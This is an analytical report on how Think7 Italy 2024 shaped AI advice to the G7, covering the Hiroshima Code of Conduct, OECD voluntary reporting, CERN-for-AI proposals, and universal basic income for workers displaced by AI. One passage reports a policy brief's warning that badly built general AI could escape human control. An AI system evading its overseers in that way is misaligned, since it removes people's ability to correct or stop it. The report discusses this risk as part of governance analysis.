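# ISPI, Think7 Italy 2024 and its AI recommendations to the G7

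## How ISPI and IAI ran Think7 Italy

Think7 (T7) is the Group of Seven (G7) engagement group for think tanks. It is outside government and sends the G7 recommendations on behalf of policy researchers. The Istituto per gli Studi di Politica Internazionale (ISPI) in Milan and the Istituto Affari Internazionali (IAI) in Rome co-chaired it in 2024, when Italy held the G7 presidency. About a quarter of the recommendations in the communiqué that T7 Italy (2024) issued that May were about artificial intelligence (AI). Tech7, a separate industry group, sometimes uses the same abbreviation.

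### The G7, its engagement groups and the two institutes

The G7 is an informal forum of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union also takes part. It has no permanent secretariat, so the country that holds the presidency, which rotates every year, hosts the leaders' summit, shapes the agenda and convenes the ministers. Italy took over from Japan on 1 January 2024 and planned 20 ministerial meetings besides the leaders' summit in Apulia in June, according to the Italian Ministry of Enterprises and Made in Italy's *G7 Industry 2024 Verona and Trento* (2024).

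Several engagement groups work alongside these meetings. Business7 represents employers' federations, Youth7 young people and Civil 7 civil society organisations. Civil 7's *About C7* calls dialogue with such groups "an important part of the G7 process", but governments are free to ignore what they hear. The chair of T7 changes with the G7 presidency. The Asian Development Bank Institute, which had run T7 for Japan, handed the chair to ISPI and IAI at a webinar on 16 November 2023, where Japanese and Italian government representatives also spoke (IAI, *T7 Handover Webinar*, 2023). The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian institute, led the group in 2025.

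ISPI was founded in 1934. EuroMeSCo, a network of Mediterranean research institutes, describes it in its profile *ISPI* as an independent think tank that serves officials, business executives, journalists and students. It does research, runs training courses and holds large conferences. According to ISPI's *Il futuro del multilateralismo* (2020), the institute had represented Italy since 2014 in Think20 (T20), the equivalent of Think7 for the G20, a wider forum that includes China, India and Brazil. When Italy held the G20 presidency in 2021, ISPI was T20's national coordinator and chair, and IAI was co-chair (T20 Italy, *Final Communiqué*, 2021). IAI coordinated five of that year's task forces and, as IAI (2021) reported, also advised the Prime Minister's Office on the G20 presidency. The two institutes therefore already knew the ministries and had worked together before they ran Think7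 in 2024.

### What the G7 had already agreed on AI

The think tanks joined work that the G7 had begun in May 2023, when its leaders, under Japan's presidency, opened the Hiroshima AI Process to negotiate rules for the most advanced AI systems. On 30 October 2023 the leaders approved eleven guiding principles and a longer Code of Conduct that turns them into actions for organizations that develop such systems. A developer that follows the code tests its systems for serious risks before and after release, publishes their capabilities and limits, secures them against theft and works on ways to label AI-generated content. The code is voluntary. In December 2023 the leaders endorsed a policy framework that combined the principles and the code with a programme of shared projects and a report on generative AI by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which does much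 of the G7's technical work. The framework also extended the principles, where applicable, to everyone who designs, deploys or uses AI. At the start of 2024 the G7 still had no working system for checking whether a company followed the code, and Italy wanted more organizations to commit to it.

IAI helped the Italian government with both problems. On 22 January 2024, it organised an event on behalf of the Presidency of the Council of Ministers (the prime minister's office), at which Japan handed Italy the G7's working group on digital policy. The event also launched a campaign for organizations to adhere to the Code of Conduct, according to IAI's *The G7 Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Advanced AI Systems* (2024).

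On 15 March, during a meeting of the G7's industry, technology and digital ministers in Verona and Trento, IAI held a discussion in Trento. It brought together the "Troika" of past, current and next presidencies (Japan, Italy and Canada), researchers from other think tanks, and companies. They discussed how to win more support for the Hiroshima AI Process and how to set up voluntary monitoring, then adopted a declaration on responsible AI adoption. IAI's *Digital Innovation and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* names Comin & Partners, a consultancy, as the funder of the institute's two AI and digital events that year. IAI did this work while co-chairing T7, so it was organising events for the government that T7 was about to advise. This makes it harder to tell where each idea came from.

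### Four task forces and 23 briefs

ISPI and IAI divided T7's work among four task forces (TF1 to TF4), each with a lead co-chair from an Italian institution and three or four other co-chairs from foreign institutes or international bodies. Outside experts then wrote 23 policy briefs for the task forces. These are short papers under the experts' own names that end in recommendations to the G7. The T7 communiqué summarises the results in 41 numbered recommendations. The last column of the table shows how many recommendations concern AI.

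| Task force | Lead co-chair | Briefs | Recommendations | On AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF1: peace, security and global governance | Antonio Missiroli, ISPI | 5 | 9 | 2 |
| TF2: energy, climate and sustainable development | Dario Scannapieco, Cassa Depositi e Prestiti | 7 | 15 | 1 |
| TF3: future of the global economy | Carlo Altomonte, Bocconi University and ISPI | 5 | 7 | 0 |
| TF4: science and digitalization | Francesco Profumo, Politecnico di Torino | 6 | 10 | 7 |
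| Total | | 23 | 41 | 10 |

People from ISPI led two of the four groups, those on security and the economy. The T7 communiqué lists Missiroli as a senior advisor at ISPI but Altomonte only as a professor at Bocconi. The programme of the Rome summit, IAI's *T7 Italy Summit* (2024), also lists Altomonte as a vice president of ISPI. IAI contributed analysis and events to the other two groups, TF2 and TF4, according to its *Think7 (T7)*. For example, one IAI researcher opened TF4's online discussion on 23 April and another chaired it. The two speakers, Alek Tarkowski of the Open Future Foundation and Jascha Stein of People-Centered Internet, both wrote TF4 briefs (IAI's *Science and Digitalization for a Better Future* has the agenda).

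This division matters for AI because TF4 was the main AI group. It produced seven of the ten AI recommendations:

- wider adherence to the Code of Conduct, with instruments to monitor it;
- technical standards and conformity assessment, meaning tests or certificates that show whether a product meets a standard;
- exchanges between cybersecurity agencies on the use of AI;
- education in AI and retraining for workers;
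- international research cooperation that builds on existing computing programmes in the United States and Europe;
- a "CERN for AI", a shared research and computing body along the lines of the European physics laboratory;
- a study of universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, as support for people who lose jobs to AI.

TF1, the group under Missiroli, added two recommendations, one for using people and AI together to detect disinformation and one for a task force on military AI. The economic group under Altomonte produced none, and the recommendation on UBI, though an economic measure, came from the science and digitalization group.

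The remaining AI recommendation, on healthcare, came from TF2, which covered topics from climate finance to pandemics. T7 Italy urged the G7 to promote an independent expert group on standards and ethical principles for medical uses of AI. The recommendation is one sentence long, and the communiqué contains no proposal for who should appoint and pay the experts or how binding their standards would be.

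The total of ten depends a little on what counts as an AI recommendation. It includes the one on research cooperation, which mentions AI only in the name of an American programme. It leaves out three TF4 recommendations on sharing biological data, training clinical and data scientists, and cloud infrastructure, all of which have some bearing on AI. Including those three would bring the total to 13. On any count, most of T7's advice that year was about other subjects, especially the war in Ukraine, trade and climate.

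### Who wrote the briefs

The annex to the T7 communiqué lists who wrote each of the 23 briefs, with their affiliations. None of them is listed under ISPI or IAI. Five briefs have AI in the title, two from TF1 and three from TF4. Their authors came from organizations including the German Marshall Fund, the European Union Institute for Security Studies, the Italian national standards body, the Global Solutions Initiative and EleutherAI, a group that builds open AI models. A sixth brief, on data cooperatives, also starts from the social effects of AI, judging by its summary on the Global Solutions Initiative's site.

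A few co-chairs in TF2 and TF3 also signed briefs of their own, but none did in TF1 and TF4, which produced all the briefs with AI in the title. The AI ideas in those briefs therefore belong to outside authors, not to ISPI. ISPI and IAI could influence the choice of subjects and chairs at the start and the selection of recommendations at the end.

### From the briefs to the communiqué

The selection of recommendations is the hardest step to trace. According to T7 Italy, the task force chairs discussed the recommendations among themselves and then presented them to an International Advisory Board. The communiqué doesn't list the board's members, show what they changed or name a drafter, yet whole papers were cut to a sentence or two at this stage. Missiroli, as lead of TF1, presumably influenced how the briefs on disinformation and military AI were condensed, and Profumo those of TF4, but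 the documents don't show how much.

T7 held its summit, "The G7 and the World: Rebuilding Bridges", at Luiss University in Rome on 13 and 14 May 2024. Each task force met for 75 minutes, and four public panels covered security, the green transition, trade and digitalization. The panel chairs followed the same split between the institutes. ISPI's president, Franco Bruni, chaired the trade panel, and its vice president, Antonio Villafranca, chaired the one on security. IAI's president, Ferdinando Nelli Feroci, chaired the digital panel, where Profumo and two of his TF4 co-chairs spoke, and its executive vice president, Ettore Greco, chaired the one on the green transition. IAI was therefore closer to most of the work on AI, while ISPI's clearest link to it was through security.

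### How the advice reached the government

Giampaolo Cutillo, who was responsible for G7 and G20 business at the Italian foreign ministry, gave the keynote speech on the first day, and Pasquale Ferrara, the ministry's director general for political affairs, was scheduled to close the second. In the preamble to the communiqué, T7 Italy promised to present the recommendations to the G7 leaders before they met in June.

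Searches in English and Italian found no record of Think7 Italy formally handing over its recommendations. The records for other groups are clearer. On 17 May the chair of Business7, Emma Marcegaglia, gave her group's proposals to Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni in person (Italian Government, *President Meloni meets with Business7 representatives*, 2024). Civil 7 reported that it presented its communiqué to the G7 presidency at its own Rome summit on 14 and 15 May (*G7 Ministers’ Meeting on Foreign Affairs*). Youth7 planned to give its text to the Italian sherpa, the official who negotiates the summit documents for the prime minister, according to Young European Leadership, which sent delegates. In 2018, when Canada held the presidency, Think7 ended its summit by handing a declaration to the G7 sherpas (IAI, *G7, le conclusioni del Think 7 Summit*).

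The missing record is weak evidence that no handover took place, because Cutillo or Ferrara could have passed the text on to colleagues. The G7 Research Group's chronology of Italy's presidency, *The Road to Italy's G7 Apulia Summit* (2024), can't settle the question, because it covers meetings of leaders and ministers and omits every engagement group. There was little time in any case, since the leaders' summit opened on 13 June, a month after the T7 summit began, and the leaders issued their communiqué on 14 June.

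### Three checks for influence

Think tanks and governments often arrive at the same ideas, so a G7 decision on AI that follows a T7 proposal does not necessarily result from it. The case for T7's influence is stronger if governments had not already adopted the idea, the later official text matches T7's proposal, and an official credits T7.

In May 2024 T7 recommended the widest possible adherence to the Code of Conduct, but the leaders had approved the code the previous October and the campaign for adherence had been running since January. If more companies joined later, T7 would at most have added support to an existing campaign. T7's influence on monitoring is harder to judge. T7 recommended monitoring two months after IAI had discussed it with the Troika in Trento, and the G7 later built a monitoring framework with the OECD's support. The framework was a central theme in February 2025,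 when IAI organised the handover of the digital working group from Italy to Canada (IAI's *Reporting Framework for the G7 HAIP Code of Conduct* (2025)). Any effect T7's people had on this may well have come through the Trento meeting rather than the communiqué.

Similar wording is weak evidence of T7's influence unless the match is fairly specific. On 11 October 2024 the G7 health ministers issued a policy brief on the opportunities and challenges of AI for the health sector. T7's healthcare recommendation covered the same subject, but T7 had proposed an independent expert group rather than a paper from ministers. Health ministers also had plenty of reasons to take up AI in 2024 without prompting from think tanks.

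Credit from an official is the most direct evidence of influence, though it can be weak. At a ceremony in December 2024, Italy's ambassador to Canada, Alessandro Cattaneo, praised Business7 for the considerable number of its recommendations that the G7 had accepted, according to the Italian Embassy in Ottawa's *Ceremony to celebrate the handover of the B7 Presidency* (2024). The account doesn't identify any of them, and hosts tend to be generous with praise on such occasions. For T7, convincing evidence would be an official naming the group and the specific recommendation that the government took up.

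## Advice on the Hiroshima AI Process and shared AI research

In the May 2024 TF4 brief *Towards Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, Gerundino, Hearn and colleagues (2024) proposed technical standards that would make the Code of Conduct testable, and an international body that would build human-level AI. In another TF4 brief from that month, *Democratic Governance of AI Systems and Datasets*, Warso and Tarkowski (2024) proposed public computing power for researchers who can't afford their own. T7 Italy took its research proposals mainly from Warso and Tarkowski. Its recommendation on monitoring the code is closer to what G7 ministers had announced in March than to either brief.

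### A standard for testing AI systems

The first clause of the Code of Conduct asks developers to identify, evaluate and mitigate risks, using both internal tests and independent external ones. It doesn't settle how much testing is enough. A company that hires an outside firm for a day and one that opens its model to several laboratories for months could both say that they comply. Gerundino and colleagues use this clause as their example of what a technical standard could add. The standard, or a set of them, would specify:

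- the types of risk that AI systems pose and the criteria for assessing them;
- the methods of assessment, including the kinds of testing, inspection or certification;
- the technical documentation required and the use of feedback from stakeholders;
- the way to evaluate the results;
- the conformity assessment schemes that apply.

The international standards bodies' joint committee on AI had already published 25 standards and was developing another 31. But these bodies work from the bottom up. Gerundino and colleagues doubted that they would cover the right subjects in time, and so asked the G7 to set up a special advisory group. The group would consult OECD experts, other specialists and people who could speak for poorer countries, and hold workshops in 2024. It would also choose the most urgent projects and press the standards bodies to take them up.

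UNI, the Italian standards body, offered to run the group's secretariat. Gerundino works at UNI's research centre, so the plan would have given a role to the first author's institution. The group would have had no authority over the standards bodies, whose independence the authors wanted to respect. It could have sped up the choice of subjects, but probably not the long negotiations that follow.

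T7 Italy reduced all this to one sentence, asking the G7 to promote risk-based standards and conformity assessment together with the OECD and other standards organisations. It left out the advisory group, the workshops and the testing example.

### Control of personal data

Gerundino and colleagues trace much of the unethical use of AI to people's lack of control over data about them. Advertisers and data brokers pay for many online services, and their interests differ from those of the people who use them. The brief contains three remedies:

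- People would decide who sees their data and on what terms. Trusted repositories, open to audit, would hold the data that people need for legal contracts.
- Groups of citizens could appoint professionals to negotiate with AI developers for them, rather as a union negotiates for workers.
- Anyone who infers something about a person from data would owe that person a duty of care, like a doctor's to a patient, and could use the inference only in the person's best interests.

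These remedies suit harms such as profiling but would do little about others the paper lists, such as autonomous weapons. The paper also acknowledges that control over data is no panacea. T7 Italy adopted none of the three remedies. Its communiqué calls in general terms for fair and transparent data governance, and recommends criteria for trusted cloud infrastructure, including privacy standards.

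### Two versions of a CERN for AI

The most ambitious proposal from Gerundino and colleagues is a Research Organization for General Intelligence (ROGI), modelled on CERN and the Human Genome Project. It would work to develop, understand, steer and distribute human-level and superhuman AI. They argue that a few companies that put profit first now drive AI development, and that a public body would counterbalance them. They also argue that scientists who share methods and benchmarks could make AI safer without holding back its development, which regulation might do.

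ROGI would link existing laboratories to a central body with state representatives and large computers of its own. Its research would include interpretability (working out how a model arrives at its outputs) and alignment (making systems pursue the goals that people intend). The authors set three milestones:

1. **Feasibility study.** A G7 task force, the OECD's AI observatory or a selection of think tanks works out the objectives, structure and cost.
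2. **Founding.** The first members commit themselves, agree on a charter and oversight, secure money or equipment and publish a research plan.
3. **Results and regulation.** ROGI develops benchmarks for assessing AI models and decides how to release its own, with limited distribution for those that seem dangerous.

The same authors warn that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people across most intellectual tasks, could escape human control if developers build it badly. They cite a 2023 survey in which about half of 2,778 AI professionals saw at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would be catastrophic for humanity.

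The plan is hard to reconcile with that warning. ROGI would set out to build the kind of systems the warning is about, and the milestones include no safety test that it must pass before it builds a more powerful one. A public laboratory also would not stop companies from racing each other, and it might join the race itself. A defender could reply that companies will build such systems anyway, and that a public body is a better place to learn how to control them. That reply depends on ROGI keeping up with the companies, and the plan leaves the cost of doing so to the feasibility study.

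Warso and Tarkowski point out that only a few companies own enough advanced chips to train the largest AI models, so universities and public interest projects depend on those companies' generosity. Work such as audits, research on bias and open-source tools suffers because industry has little reason to pay for it. Their first recommendation is an international institution that would provide computing power for AI in the public interest. It would build on programmes in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, which they see as limited by their national or regional scope. They borrow the name "CERN for AI" from the Confederation of Laboratories for AI Research in Europe, which had already proposed such a body.

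This institution could also do research and develop AI, so the two plans overlap. But it would serve many separate projects and be useful even if nobody ever built human-level AI, whereas ROGI has a single scientific goal that may be dangerous to reach.

T7 Italy chose the computing version. Its seventh TF4 recommendation names the same American and European programmes as Warso and Tarkowski, and the eighth asks for a CERN for AI that would supply computing resources and support "public interest AI development", a phrase from their brief. The communiqué does not mention ROGI, AGI, human extinction or loss of control, and refers only in general terms to AI's "widely perceived risks" and to misuse. The task force chairs may have found computing power easier to agree on than superhuman AI, but no published document gives their reasons. A leader who read only the communiqué would not have learned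 of the fear behind the first brief's call to put AI research under public control.

Neither version appears in the statements that G7 digital ministers issued in March and October 2024. The evidence for 2026 is thinner. Marconi (2026), in *G7 France*, gives examples of progress by G7 governments: the EU's InvestAI initiative, which aims to mobilise €200 billion; a German "living lab" for smaller firms; and a French guarantee fund of €24 million. These are European or national programmes, the same limitation that Warso and Tarkowski had pointed out two years earlier. On this evidence, the global facility that T7 wanted was still only a proposal.

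### Harmonising policy and monitoring the code

About 70 countries had launched more than 1,000 AI policy initiatives, often in isolation. In their fifth recommendation, Warso and Tarkowski therefore ask the G7 to work with the UN, the OECD and the G20 on a task force to bring national policies closer together, a code of conduct for building training datasets, and a framework for monitoring AI systems in use, including what the public thinks of them.

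G7 members disagree about whether AI rules should be binding. Maremonti (2024), in *The G7 and AI Governance*, a paper for IAI, contrasts the voluntary commitments that the United States preferred with the EU's risk-based regulation. A task force could compare the two approaches, but Warso and Tarkowski don't explain how it would reconcile them. T7 Italy left out both the task force and the dataset code.

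T7's request for wider adherence to the Code of Conduct, and for ways to monitor that adherence, closely resembles a plan that G7 ministers had published two months earlier. Neither brief contains the request. Gerundino and colleagues wanted standards, while Warso and Tarkowski wanted to monitor AI systems in use rather than companies' adherence to the code.

### From Trento to the reporting framework

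On 15 March 2024 the industry, technology and digital ministers of the G7 (2024) promised to develop mechanisms for monitoring how organisations apply the code, with the OECD's support. An annex to their declaration lists three actions: involve more partners, introduce monitoring tools, and continue joint projects with international bodies. The ministers wanted the tools to make developers accountable and to show whether the code was effective. T7's recommendation in May covers the first two actions in different words, so the ministers' plan may well have influenced the think tanks rather than the reverse.

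IAI's discussion in Trento on the same day produced a separate text, the *Trento AI Declaration*. Its signatories were Japanese, Italian and Canadian ministers or junior ministers, 16 companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, and two think tank experts, Andrea Renda and Gregory Allen. They stressed the importance of continued work on "an implementation framework" for the code, but the companies didn't promise to accept any monitoring.

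IAI's meeting fell on the day of the ministers' declaration, so it probably came too late to put monitoring on their agenda. It could still have affected how the monitoring was designed, because the OECD's trial began only in July. IAI wasn't the only source of advice, since Allen had co-written a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies that March, with recommendations on advancing the code under Italy's presidency. The ministers welcomed IAI's event of 22 January, but they didn't name IAI or welcome an idea from T7.

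The G7 leaders returned to the subject in their Apulia communiqué in June, where, according to Maremonti, they called for a pilot project to design a reporting framework and for a robust monitoring mechanism. The Italian G7 Presidency's *G7 Digital & Tech Working Group Finalizes Reporting Framework* (2024) gives a more modest account, in which the leaders reaffirmed a commitment to develop the framework with the OECD.

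The OECD ran the pilot from 19 July to 6 September with 20 organisations in 10 countries, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*. Digital ministers discussed the findings in Cernobbio on 15 October. The G7's *Ministerial Meeting on Technology and Digital* (2024) sets out their plan for a brand to identify participating organisations. Italy announced the finished framework on 23 December, and the OECD opened it for reports on 7 February 2025.

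This sequence offers little evidence that T7 influenced the G7, and the final product matches T7's wording only loosely. T7 asked for instruments to monitor implementation, and the G7 produced a questionnaire in which organisations describe their own conduct. T7 also gets no official credit. The Italian presidency traced the framework from Trento through Apulia to Cernobbio without mentioning T7, and its summary in the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024) also starts from Trento. The presidency thanked research institutions, which could include T7 members, for their input to the pilot, but it didn't single those members out.

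### IAI's later work on monitoring, competition and privacy

IAI kept working on these questions after the T7 summit. In a November 2024 paper, Maremonti warned that the G7's AI work could stagnate unless governments turned its principles into concrete measures. She recommended letting companies and other stakeholders observe G7 working groups, and relying more on the OECD and UNESCO for continuity between presidencies. She also called the OECD pilot a milestone towards making AI principles enforceable, which seems too strong because the pilot is a voluntary questionnaire with no penalties.

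IAI held two events in October 2024, one on competition and one on privacy, timed to meetings of G7 regulators. IAI's Ettore Greco published a commentary on each subject that month. In *Fostering AI Innovation and Competition*, he acknowledged that a few companies might use their control of chips, data and cloud services to shut out rivals. But he cautioned that premature intervention could itself stifle competition, and saw a role for voluntary codes such as the G7's. In *Balancing Privacy and Innovation in AI Adoption across the G7*, he called for new mechanisms to give people more control over their data. Gerundino and colleagues share that aim, but Greco's suggestions are milder: removing personal details from training data, controlling access to it and checking models for bias. Neither commentary cites a T7 brief.

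Amazon Web Services, which sells the cloud computing that AI developers need, paid for the two October events, according to IAI's *The G7 Policy Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence*. IAI's *The G7 and AI Governance* names Microsoft as the funder of the institute's wider project that year on AI regulation and monitoring systems. Both companies had an interest in light regulation. That doesn't make the arguments wrong, and Greco's caution about a young market is common among regulators too. Still, Warso and Tarkowski wanted governments to build an alternative to the big companies' computers, while IAI's later commentary on competition mostly recommended study and dialogue.

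### Who reports, and what they report

Under the framework, organisations answer questions on seven themes that together cover the code's 11 actions. The themes include risk evaluation, information security, incident management and the labelling of AI-generated content. The OECD publishes the full answers under the organisations' names and invites annual updates.

Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* names 13 companies that had committed to reporting at the launch. Seven are Japanese and six are American, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The list includes no European companies, and it omits Meta, IBM and Oracle, which had all backed the declaration in Trento.

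In 2025 the OECD published 25 reports. The number of reporting organisations was still 25 on 4 May 2026, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a page by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group. The OECD then simplified the questionnaire, partly to attract smaller firms, and introduced the new version around the G7 digital ministers' meeting in late May. It received 31 reports between June and September, according to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management* (November 2026).

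The rise from 25 to 31 is modest, and the two rounds aren't strictly comparable because the new version puts more emphasis on organisations that use advanced AI as well as those that develop it. Some of the 31 may also have reported in 2025. Two years after T7 asked for the widest possible adherence, a few dozen organisations were taking part. Others may follow the code without reporting, but there is no public count of them.

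The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* (December 2026) covers AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Of the 31 organisations, 26 build or deploy agents, and 20 of those reported specific practices for identifying the risks. Only eight of the 26 described assessments of the whole system, including the tools, data and other software that an agent can reach. This matters because a model that is harmless in a chat window can do damage once it has access to a company's files or payment system. The other 18 may do such assessments without having reported them, which is a basic problem with self-reported evidence.

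### The case for and against voluntary reporting

All G7 members could accept voluntary reporting despite their differences over regulation, and it took less than a year to get from the Trento declaration to a working system. A single format can also spare companies from describing the same practices differently in each country. Salesforce, which took part in the first round, makes this case in the OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*, though a company that chose to report is not a neutral judge. Publication also puts some pressure on companies, because customers, journalists and regulators can compare what a company says about its safety tests with what it does.

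However, companies with the least to show can decline to take part without penalty. Those that do report choose what to disclose, and being listed by the OECD is neither an endorsement nor a certification, as CADE notes. The OECD also states that taking part doesn't amount to compliance with any other framework, so a report can't replace a company's duties under the EU's AI Act.

Comparison has also been difficult. The Mexican university UDLAP considers the first version's flexible format one of its greatest strengths but also sees limits in it. In 2026, the OECD tried to make comparison easier by adding tick-box answers to the written ones, so readers can count how many organisations report a given practice.

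A ticked box for external testing doesn't show whether the tests were any good. Finding that out would take agreed methods, criteria for judging the results and someone independent to check them, which is roughly what Gerundino and colleagues had asked for. Monitoring and standards were the first two digital policy recommendations in T7's communiqué. The G7's reporting framework provides a weak form of monitoring without the standards.

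## Advice on jobs and on AI for Africa

Warso and Tarkowski's brief also covers workers whose jobs AI might replace and countries that have little AI of their own. The T7 communiqué included the brief's boldest proposal, a universal basic income, but left out its proposals for public datasets and open-source AI, which aim partly to help poorer countries.

### The labour proposals

The fourth recommendation from Warso and Tarkowski has four parts:

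- The OECD or a similar body would map UBI experiments around the world, recording their costs and any abuse as well as their benefits. The G7 could then design a UBI model of its own.
- Governments would run simulations or stress tests of ways to pay for UBI.
- They would link the payments to the productivity gains from generative AI, after checking that this wouldn't discourage firms from investing.
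- G7 countries would share ways of teaching AI skills, from primary school to adult education, along with critical thinking and creativity.

The UBI part goes back to *Resisting or Rebooting the Rise of the Robots?*, a February 2024 study by Küsters and Poli, two of the brief's contributors. They described UBI as a form of collective insurance, and argued that people would accept the rapid spread of AI more readily if they could count on some income whatever happened to their jobs. They also saw UBI as a return on the data that citizens give AI companies for free.

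T7 Italy kept universal basic income and the stress tests in nearly the same words as the brief. It left out the survey of experiments and the link to AI gains, so the communiqué includes no possible source of funding.

### Where the job figures come from

The brief estimates that 10% of European jobs are at risk of displacement in the short to medium term. Küsters and Poli label this figure their own estimate and base it on a comparison of six studies, which measure very different things. One estimates that AI could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of 80% of American workers, another that automation could take over 29.5% of American working hours by 2030. A third reports that 20% of workers in finance and manufacturing are very worried about losing their jobs. A study for the International Labour Organization estimates that 5.5% of jobs in high-income countries are at risk.

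Küsters and Poli give no formula for turning these results into a single number, so the 10% is an informed guess. They apply it to the EU's 195 million workers to get about 20 million people. *Labour market implications of generative AI*, a brief for the G20 that also proposes UBI, says about three jobs in ten are at high risk.

The other figures have a firmer basis. They come from *Gen-AI* (Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues, 2024), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) staff paper that covers 142 countries. *Gen-AI* sorts occupations by two measures. Exposure is the overlap between what AI can do and the abilities a job requires. Complementarity is how far the job's social and physical setting protects the worker from replacement, so that AI is more likely to help than to take over. The table gives the shares of employment.

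| Economies | High exposure, low complementarity | High exposure, high complementarity | Total exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced | 33% | 27% | 60% |
| Emerging market | 24% | 16% | 40% |
| Low-income | 18% | 8% | 26% |

Warso and Tarkowski take their 33% for developed countries from the first column and their 40% and 26% for poorer ones from the last. The comparable figures, 33% for developed countries and 24% for emerging economies, suggest that AI threatens a larger share of jobs in developed countries, but someone who reads the three numbers together could easily conclude the opposite.

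### Why exposure is not job loss

Judges' and clerks' jobs are both highly exposed to AI, because it is good at analysing text. But few societies would let a machine rule on cases unsupervised, so Cazzaniga and colleagues expect AI to make judges more productive. Clerks have less protection, and demand for their work may fall, though this could lead to slower wage growth rather than dismissal.

The percentages are also relative, because the IMF researchers count a job as highly exposed if it scores above the median occupation. This ranks jobs but doesn't predict how many will disappear. The researchers also hold the tasks in each job fixed and leave out how fast firms adopt AI. These choices could make the figures too high, but also too low, since the researchers expected some jobs to become less protected as AI became more accurate.

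Evidence on AI's economic effects so far is mixed. Küsters and Poli cite a study of an online platform for freelancers, where generative AI reduced advertised jobs by 2% and monthly earnings by 5.2%. They also cite researchers at the European Central Bank, who found that the share of employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had grown in Europe during the 2010s. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka still described AI's economic effects as disappointing outside narrow uses such as coding and telemarketing in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (September 2026). They attributed this to slow adoption and the time firms need to reorganise. But they also cited research from 2025 in which AI development reduced workers' share of income across European regions.

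If AI reduces pay before it eliminates jobs, UBI has one advantage over unemployment benefit, because people wouldn't have to lose their jobs to receive it.

### What a stress test would have to estimate

A stress test of UBI starts with the gross cost, which is the payment multiplied by the population. Küsters and Poli took the €560 a month that Finland paid in a trial in 2017 and adjusted it for the cost of living in each eurozone country. For Italy this gives about €460 a month. As an illustration:

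€460 × 12 months × 58.85 million people ≈ €325 billion a year

For the whole eurozone, their table adds up to about €1,930 billion, or 17% of GDP. (The text of the study has €1,229 billion, apparently by mistake.)

The net cost would be lower, because a government would save money on the benefits that UBI replaced and recover some of the payments through tax. It would also have to estimate how many people would work less and how much revenue the gains from AI could bring in. If those gains had to cover the entire €325 billion, and the government collected 40% of every extra euro of income (an arbitrary rate), AI would have to add more than €800 billion a year to Italian incomes. For the eurozone, the same rate would require GDP to rise by over 40%.

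The research institute DIW Berlin ran a more careful simulation for Germany, which Küsters and Poli summarise. It tested a UBI of €1,200 a month for adults and €600 for children. This would cost €1.1 trillion a year, about a quarter of the country's output, and save about €100 billion in existing benefits. A 50% tax on all income from work and capital, together with VAT and a carbon tax, left a gap of almost €200 billion. Küsters and Poli regard such a scheme as financially feasible in a basic sense, which seems optimistic given that gap.

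In 2017 the OECD found that if a UBI for working-age people added nothing to public spending, the payments would be well below the poverty line and some people already receiving benefits would be worse off.

The political obstacles in Italy were at least as large. In July 2023 Giorgia Meloni's government had abolished the *reddito di cittadinanza*, a benefit for poor households that had cost €28.7 billion over four years. The UBI in the example would cost more than ten times as much in a single year. Küsters and Poli themselves thought it premature to discuss UBI in Italy.

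### Would UBI help?

Finland paid 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month for two years, even if they found work. Their employment and well-being rose, and Küsters and Poli conclude that this proved the critics wrong. That conclusion is too strong, because the trial included only unemployed people, who knew the payments would end, and it didn't test the taxes that a national scheme would need.

Models allow a comparison with other policies. D’Alessandro, Distefano and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Responses to Labour-Saving Technologies*, simulated three responses to automation:

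- Basic income reduced inequality considerably but unemployment only moderately, and it increased the government's deficit.
- A job guarantee was effective against unemployment, but it too increased the deficit.
- Shorter working hours reduced both inequality and the deficit, and raised the share of income that goes to wages.

These results depend on the model's assumptions, but they suggest that the G7 should have compared UBI with its alternatives. The survey in the T7 brief would have covered only UBI experiments.

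UBI may also do nothing to slow layoffs. In the model of *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), each firm automates tasks until

s − ℓ/N = kα

Here s is what a firm saves by automating a task, ℓ is the spending the economy loses when laid-off workers buy less, N is the number of firms, and kα is the cost of automating further, which rises with the share of tasks already automated (α). Each firm bears only one Nth of the lost spending, so together the firms automate more than is good for them. UBI isn't in the equation. It raises living standards but doesn't change each firm's decision, at least for the kind of UBI in this model. Only a policy that changes the cost or benefit of automating one more task, such as a tax on automation, would change that decision. This wouldn't trouble Küsters and Poli, who want AI to spread quickly and oppose robot taxes, but it matters to anyone who hopes UBI will save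 jobs.

The idea of linking payments to AI gains has held up better. Growiec and colleagues expect that once AI can do all essential work, most income will go to the owners of computers and robots, so they favour either giving everyone a share of that capital or using capital taxes to fund a UBI that rises with capital income. The brief's term, "productivity gains", is vaguer. Some of the gains might go to customers as lower prices, and some to foreign AI companies that an Italian tax couldn't easily reach.

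### The G7's action plan on AI at work

In their Apulia communiqué of June 2024, the G7 leaders asked their labour ministers for an action plan on AI in the world of work. The ministers adopted it in Cagliari that September. The plan focuses on training, workers' rights, safety and dialogue between employers and unions, and contains no proposal for UBI.

The overlap with T7 is therefore mainly in training. So many governments and institutes were recommending training in 2024 that the overlap is poor evidence of T7's influence. The ministers planned for people who would keep working alongside AI, while Warso and Tarkowski had also asked what should happen to people who could not.

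### Public datasets and open-source AI

Developers train large language models mostly on English text, so the models tend to work less well in other languages. This makes them less useful in much of the world and keeps expertise in English-speaking economies. Warso and Tarkowski argue that models built for a particular language can be cheaper and can develop local talent, but the data to train them is often missing. Their second recommendation is for the G7 to fund high-quality public datasets to fill these gaps.

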